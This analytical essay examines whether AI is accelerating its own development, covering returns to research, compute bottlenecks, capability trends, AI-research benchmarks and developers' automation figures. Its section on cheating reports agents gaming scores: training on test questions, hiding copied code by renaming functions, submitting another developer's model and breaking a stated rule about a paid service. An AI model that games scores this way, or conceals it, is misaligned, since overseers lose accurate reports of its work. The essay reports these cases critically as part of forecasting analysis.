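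If this is right, much of what looked like a stream of discoveries was a few old discoveries that brought larger gains as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of ever-larger models that all use the same refinement, which makes them twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every size. Nothing new is invented during the series, yet its efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, and not at all when measured against the ordinary transformer.

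The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and applying the LSTM results at 2023 scale means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments didn't cover post-training or better data. Ho also notes that AI improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if gains come mainly from scale.

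### From efficiency to returns

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Companies spend on both researchers and computing, so the growth rate of effort is an average of the growth rates of the two, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose researchers account for one-third of spending and their number grows 2.5-fold a year, while computing accounts for two-thirds and grows 3.3-fold. The number of researchers then doubles 1.32 times a year and computing doubles 1.72 times, for a weighted average of 1.59 doublings, which roughly triples effort. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, it doubles 1.81 times, and the return is 1.81 divided by 1.59, or 1.14.

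| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Fixed data and model size | 0.43 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× to 2.5× | Pre-training at the largest scale | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.00 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | All of training, as Cunningham and colleagues cite it | 1.14 |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | All of training, best guess | 2.09 (0.6 to 3.6) |
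| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Catching up with existing models | 2.5 to 3.7 |

The spread comes almost entirely from the efficiency figures. If staff made up two-thirds of effort instead of one-third, effort would grow by a factor of 2.7 a year instead of 3, and no row would change much.

The speed of takeoff depends heavily on r. In the earlier toy example, where the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings would take about 41 months at r = 0.83, 14 months at 1.14 and just over six months at 2.09. The historical record can therefore support forecasts of either a fast or a slow takeoff, and a forecast that relies on a single value of r deserves little confidence.

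The inputs to the formula also cover different periods and groups. The staff growth figures are for a few leading companies after 2022, while the estimate of threefold efficiency growth is for a whole field over the decade before. The formula is exact only when efficiency grows at a constant rate, and it would mislead if research effort had jumped recently but had not yet produced results.

Scale is a bigger problem. If larger training runs produced much of the gain, the calculation attributes to researchers a gain that came from chips, and every value in the table is too high for a company whose stock of chips has stopped growing. In his essay, Ho weighs this against his own higher estimate of progress, which raises r. He concluded that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he had thought, though he doesn't rule it out. AI researchers might get their gains from building better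 training environments instead.

### Whether scarce experiments would choke the loop

Even if the estimate is right, a return above 1 doesn't establish that a software intelligence explosion would happen. In the past, research labour and computing grew together, whereas in a software intelligence explosion only the AI labour grows. Whether that is enough depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, researchers and experimental compute are useful only in fixed proportions. If it is well above 1, a company short of chips can make up for it with more research labour.

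As a rough calculation, suppose computing makes up two-thirds of research effort and automation multiplies labour by 900, the figure in Forethought's simulation, while the number of chips stays fixed. Research effort then rises about 160-fold if the elasticity is 2.6 and about tenfold if it is 1. If it is 0.5, effort can never rise by more than half, no matter how many AI researchers the company adds.

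Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for the loop:

- **Above 1:** the loop sustains itself if r is above 1.
- **Exactly 1:** r multiplied by labour's share of effort has to exceed 1. With labour at one-third, r would have to be above 3, and even the tenfold estimate of progress gives only 2.09.
- **Below 1:** the loop fades unless software gets easier to improve, in percentage terms, as it gets better. In that case, human researchers alone would already be producing an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

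Like the toy example, these conditions ignore any gain in the quality of the AI researchers, which would make the loop stronger.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate the elasticity from companies' spending. Computing has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies have shifted their spending towards computing as a result, this suggests the two are substitutes. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would easily allow an explosion.

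They also ran a second version, in which a company needs experiments close in size to its best current model. Computing got cheaper, but models grew so quickly that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of spending to computing, which in this version suggests that they couldn't replace it with researchers. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

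Which of these two answers is right depends on how large experiments have to be, and the data can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but any change in it over time would distort them. The second version is affected most, because the assumption determines how many large experiments each company could run. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu advise caution, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

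The disagreement is about how much a good researcher can learn from small experiments. With more labour, a developer can design each test more carefully, discard weak ideas before they use any chips, and predict the results of large runs from small ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, has already found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent.

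However, Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at full size. Other ideas look unpromising at small scale but work well in larger models. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, so a researcher limited to small models might have dropped it. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the two most valuable changes of the past decade looked modest in small tests.

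I find the case for some bottleneck stronger than the case for none, but how severe it would be remains unmeasured.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to estimate how much extra labour and compute would speed up research. A company could give teams random amounts of AI labour and experimental compute, or ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers or twice the chips. Until someone does this, theorists have to assume an answer or avoid the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper from October, names experimental compute as a possible bottleneck but leaves it out of its model.

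### Whether AI is already speeding up progress

If AI were already accelerating its own development, models should be improving faster than before. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, found that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before.

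That is a clear acceleration, but it began ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, which is too early for automated AI research to be the likely cause. Reasoning models are a more likely one. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 4.5 points per doubling of efficiency, and at that rate a tenfold gain from reasoning would add about 15 points. Since April 2024 the index has risen roughly 17 points more than it would have at its old pace. One change of method could therefore explain most of the difference, although the tenfold figure comes from only a few tests.

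The pace has hardly changed since then. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024, and the step from GPT-5 to Astra works out at about 16. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that Epoch AI's measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, while Anthropic's suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend. Epoch AI's independent measurements deserve more weight because Anthropic was assessing its own products.

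AI's part in the work grew over this period. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. This is compatible with a steady index, because AI's help may still be too small to show up, or it may be making up for ideas that are harder to find or for slower growth in training compute.

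The index can't separate these explanations, because it combines the effects of software and chips. At 4.5 points per doubling, 15 points a year is a tenfold annual gain from the two combined. If training compute still grew at its long-run rate of 4- to 5-fold a year, software contributed only a 2- to 2.5-fold gain, and r would be below 1. If training compute barely grew, software contributed nearly all of the tenfold gain, and r would be about 2. Outsiders have had little reliable data on training compute since 2024.

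METR's time horizons show a similar trend up to early 2026. A model's time horizon is METR's estimate of how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

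In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent but has only a modest effect on the trend. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, the January figures imply a doubling every 113 days. If the correction took the full 20 per cent off the newer model and nothing off the older one, the doubling time would be about 130 days. The doubling time matters far more to forecasts than the current level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, calculated that AI would reach month-long tasks about 4.8 years after o1 with a doubling every 218 days, and less than two years after o1 with a doubling every 89 days.

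A shortening doubling time is still weak evidence of a feedback loop. METR notes that a system able to finish tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon without being infinitely capable, so horizons could rise sharply while the underlying ability grew steadily. More chips could also explain the shortening. Whitfill and colleagues argue that horizons grow in proportion to computing, and that the slower computing growth in OpenAI's projections would delay month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability by seven years compared with the simple trend. But their model rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, so it isn't evidence against one.

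The most recent horizon estimates are the least reliable. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. In its original paper, METR expected substantial automation of AI research, and faster progress as a result, once horizons reached tens of hours. It would need longer tasks to see whether that has begun.

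## Tests of AI systems on AI research tasks

The most direct way to test whether AI systems can take over AI research is to give them research tasks and compare their work with people's. Most existing tests use tasks that a computer can score, because computer scoring is cheap and objective. AI systems now do very well on the narrowest of these tasks and much worse on open-ended questions.

### Making training code faster

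Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

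Anthropic calls the latest result superhuman, but the human figure is the time a person needs to reach a fairly modest speed-up, not the largest speed-up a person could achieve in a few weeks. The result also depends on how slow the original code was, and code that engineers have tuned for years has much less room for improvement. The test is better evidence of a trend, because the task stayed the same while the speed-up grew 17-fold in eleven months.

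The company Prime Intellect got a result similar to Anthropic's. Its agents beat the human baseline in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

### Post-training a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger part of the work. An agent starts with a base model, which has had no post-training, and has to raise the model's score on one benchmark. It has ten hours, one H100 (a data-centre AI chip) and internet access, but no starter code or training data. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 such tasks.

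In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Google model with 4 billion parameters to write short computer programs. It found a public dataset, filtered out anything resembling the test and began training on about 200,000 examples. The training timed out after nearly six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file, and the trained model solved 29 per cent of the problems. Claude used its remaining time on a slightly larger run, which reached 37 per cent. The base model had solved none of the 20 problems it tried. Running Claude itself cost $4.62.

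| Agent or model | Reported | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, no training | March 2026 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | March 2026 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2026 | 17.1 |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | March 2026 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 34.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Locus | August 2026 | 44.7 |
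| Official post-trained models | March 2026 | 51.1 |

Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the best score more than quadrupled in under a year. The early part of that rise is less impressive than it looks, because base models often fail by putting their answers in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt fix much of this without any training. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily. The August scores are well above that.

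Those scores come from *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Locus, software from the start-up Intology that organises a model's research, added more than ten points to Opus 5's score. Intology reports that the benchmark's creators verified the result and checked it for cheating. In a separate test with more than 4,000 H100 hours, Locus beat the official version of the smallest base model. Clark expects an agent to pass 51.1 per cent on the standard test before the end of 2026.

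That would not mean agents had matched the teams behind the official models. Those teams used thousands of GPU hours to make one model that is good at many things, while an agent trains a separate specialist for each benchmark. Results also vary widely between benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that, with one of the base models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5 per cent at turning requests into correctly formatted commands, compared with 84 for the official version, but only 13.6 in creative writing, compared with 49.2.

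### Open problems with a score

Researchers can also devise a score for a problem that nobody has solved. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) did this for the question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was based on the gap between the lowest expected result, the weak model's own performance, and the highest, the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

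*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on ten faults in model behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and helping with harmful requests disguised by a trick prompt. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents saw each other's scores and could build on each other's code.

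The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours devising a method. Each had written a paper on one of the faults. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

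Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. With only about four human ideas per fault, the agents would probably have won even if their ideas were no better on average. I think the experiment is better evidence of the value of cheap search than of who has better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

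Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, and found no difference. They suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such tasks. However, both sets of agents had read the same human research, and most of them used variations of known techniques. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper.

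The methods may also have harmed the models in a way the scoring didn't reflect. The small models got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the faults, including deception. Each drop was small enough to pass the check for damage, but such a consistent pattern is hard to explain by chance.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated behaviour audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This experiment is closer than the other tests to an AI system training its successor, although the aim was to make the successor better behaved rather than more capable.

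### Cheating on the score

A scored agent can sometimes raise its score without doing the work. In PostTrainBench, a separate model inspects each run for cheating, and flagged runs get the untrained model's score. Several agents trained their models on the test questions. Opus 4.6 copied some into its training data and in one case renamed functions in a way that hid their origin. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, failed to train its model and submitted the official version instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, but did so anyway at about hour seven, probably because the rule was no longer in the text it could see.

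Opus 4.6 had the highest score in March and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. One model is weak evidence for that, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the second-highest score, was never flagged.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those cases, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. If a developer used such scores to choose the training methods for its next model, undetected cheating would make its progress look faster than it was.

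### Research questions without a score

Much of AI research has no single metric to improve, so some developers have tested their systems by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored high enough to be accepted at a 2025 workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and conference reviews are unreliable. Experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review process had been repeated.

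Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects, without knowing the correct answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

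Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits and full web access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers. The organisers fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable final draft, but did not help with the research itself.

The original authors rejected both papers. On the conference's six-point scale, the personality paper scored 2 (reject) and the alarm paper scored 1 (strong reject).

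Both agents gave up on their best ideas too early. The one working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours, when the first thing it tried showed some promise. The one working on the alarm tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after small tests on data with artificial changes. With about 110 hours left, it argued that no such alarm could exist instead of starting again. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

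The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents used less than half of their model credits, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline. Both papers broke the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

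The agents did much better at the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. The organisers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers.

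Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the organisers also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases probably don't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers found many of the same faults.

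A stronger objection is that models have improved since. There is some reason to expect that Opus 5 and Fable 5 might do better, because trial runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning had produced worse papers. When the alarm task was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used more realistic data but otherwise failed in much the same way. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. Until then, their results show how well agents performed in mid-2026 but give little evidence of how quickly agents are improving at open-ended work.

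### Whether AI tools speed up human developers

AI that can't complete a research project alone may still help people work faster. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

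The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that tasks took the returning programmers about 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

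METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks where AI helped most, and METR decided to change its design. Still, participants' beliefs in the first trial differed from the measured results, so figures based on people's own estimates, such as the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported, should be treated with caution.

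### Research judgement

Research judgement is the ability to decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Agents may have done well on Chen and colleagues' tasks and badly on those of Kirgis and colleagues because the latter required more of this judgement. An agent can succeed by trying many ideas if a leaderboard soon shows whether each one works, but otherwise it has to judge whether a disappointing result means that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too small. None of these tests measured whether an agent can choose a worthwhile problem, because people chose the problems in all of them.

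Anthropic tried to measure a small part of this ability. It chose 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had made a poor decision, and showed models only what had happened up to that point. Another model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. The trend is informative, but the comparison favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher chose poorly.

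Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even without good judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the kind of open-ended work they tested may not be essential for faster AI progress. The historical evidence fits this argument less well. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of a decade's efficiency gains to just two changes, and someone had to recognise that those were worth pursuing.

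AI reviewers might eventually make up for some of the missing judgement. If they could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their assessments to train AI systems to do better research, much as they use test results to train them to write better code. Kirgis and colleagues thought the reviewers' sensible criticisms hinted at this ability. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

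### Small tests and real training runs

These tests are tiny compared with the work of building a leading model. PostTrainBench uses one GPU for ten hours, and most of Chen and colleagues' methods trained for half an hour. An agent can fail a hundred times at that size, but a developer can't try 150 versions of a full training run and keep the best.

Small experiments can also mislead, as Alex Paino's experience with GPT-4.5 and the April study's trouble at production scale suggest. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each test of a possible fix much slower. An agent doing that research would need to choose its experiments well, which is the skill existing tests measure least.

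## What developers report about automating their own research

Tests on a single GPU leave out most of what a developer's staff do in a working week. Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures showing that AI does a large and growing part of this everyday work. Nearly all the figures count activity, such as lines of code, tasks or hours of agent time, but takeoff depends on how much faster the models improve as a result. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of that speedup for Anthropic, putting progress at roughly double the earlier pace.

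### Lines of code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the shared codebase that Anthropic runs on, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic calculates the share by dividing the lines it can trace to Claude by all the lines merged. The result is, if anything, too low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and the total includes files generated by other software. Anthropic's leaders have quoted 90 per cent or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

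A dispute in 2025 had already shown how much depends on the definition. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Seven months later, press articles reported him as saying that this was true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research argued in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that it wasn't. By the stricter definition, the prediction came true late, if at all.

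Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The figure is old, and most of Google's programmers don't work on AI research, so it has little bearing on the feedback loop.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the number had hardly changed. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

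Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

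Quality seems to be rising too. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A task counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent finished it without needing correction.

### What staff think AI does for them

The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration comes from a poll Anthropic ran in March 2026 and published in June. Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was four times. Anthropic expects the real figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

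By October, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they produced, on average, about 12 times as much as they would without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

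People also tend to report speed when the question is about value. METR (2026) surveyed engineers and researchers about both. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because finishing a minor chore in a tenth of the time adds little value.

### Tasks that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic tried a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most at present. At AL3, Claude can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

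Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, develop and test a solution and deploy it without human involvement. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

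Anthropic worked out these percentages from Slack messages and other internal records, and it says it used its own models to do the rating, which might rate work by models in the same family too highly. The line between AL3 and AL4 is also a matter of degree, since it depends on how closely a person directs the task. With more than 90 per cent of the work already at AL3 or above, a modest improvement in Claude or a slightly more lenient rating could move many tasks up to AL4 at once. So the rise to 26 per cent probably reflects a real change in how people work at Anthropic, but it doesn't mean Claude became 26 times as useful in six months.

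Forecasts that extrapolate the index have the same problem. The last tasks to move up the scale will probably be the ones that depend most on judgement, and progress on earlier tasks is a poor guide to how long those will take. One such forecast, by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly near-full automation by the end of that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes it with approval.

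### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used its own measurements to judge that it had met the goal. People still set the priorities, decide which results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up a system or deploy it.

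At the start of the year, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the total time people worked.

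Running time doesn't measure output, however, because an agent might spend eight hours on something a good engineer would do in one, or the reverse. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

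OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more informative. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty, as rated by an AI classifier. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once. This is consistent with the claim, since an intern by OpenAI's definition works under direction, but it means that a researcher usually couldn't hand over a day's work and ignore it. The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may well include many of the less tidy research questions.

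OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, measuring it in tokens, the fragments of text a model produces. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. Choosing a research direction takes few words compared with writing the code for it, so token counts would probably understate planning even if agents did more of it.

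There are signs that researchers have stopped asking one another for help with routine problems. Attendance has fallen at the troubleshooting office hours held by several OpenAI teams, and one team has stopped holding them. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown a great deal since 2025, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents.

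### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 60 spent on coding and 40 on choosing the experiment, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, coding takes six hours and the whole project takes 46. The project is then about 2.2 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 40 hours, so faster coding alone could never make the project more than 2.5 times faster.

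Both companies describe running into something like Amdahl's law. Anthropic found that human code review became a new bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. Its staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other limits ease.

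Anthropic's figures don't fit the example's assumption that every project needs a fixed amount of code. Under that assumption, its code output would have grown by the same factor as its research, at most 2.5, but it grew eightfold. Now that code takes less effort to write, researchers must be using it in new ways, perhaps to build more tools or run more checks. METR researcher Kwa (2026) worked out what this implies about their productivity.

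He assumed that researchers once spent half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. The simplest economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, multiplies the two inputs together after raising each to the power of its share of the time:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, research output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.83 times.

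That model assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate extent. Kwa finds that the overall gain barely changes if this is wrong, staying between about 2.75 and 2.9 times. If code is a poor replacement for thinking and planning, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive to get eight times the code. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers would spend much more of their time coding, and making each hour about five times as productive would be enough.

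The quality of the code makes more difference. If AI speeds up trivial code much more than important code, Kwa's range drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as the midpoint of that range. If Anthropic's code is padded by that much, the true increase in code is 4.4-fold, and the gain per researcher is roughly twofold. People may also write code because it has become fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times but warns that some of his colleagues disagree.

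Even that is the gain per researcher, and research also needs chips. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. With the same computing, 2.5 times as much research labour makes progress about 1.7 times faster. To double the pace, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive. Under these assumptions, a developer could produce eight times as much code while making progress less than twice as fast as before.

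The formula is also a check on the October polls. If Anthropic's staff really were 12 times as productive, research would be going almost four times as fast. METR's estimate is about half that, which suggests that the staff exaggerated, that a shortage of computing power held them back more than the formula allows for, or both.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research, and the company has measured itself against a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the overall pace of its AI progress. In April 2026 it judged itself "well short" of that in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the gain was in engineering rather than research judgement.

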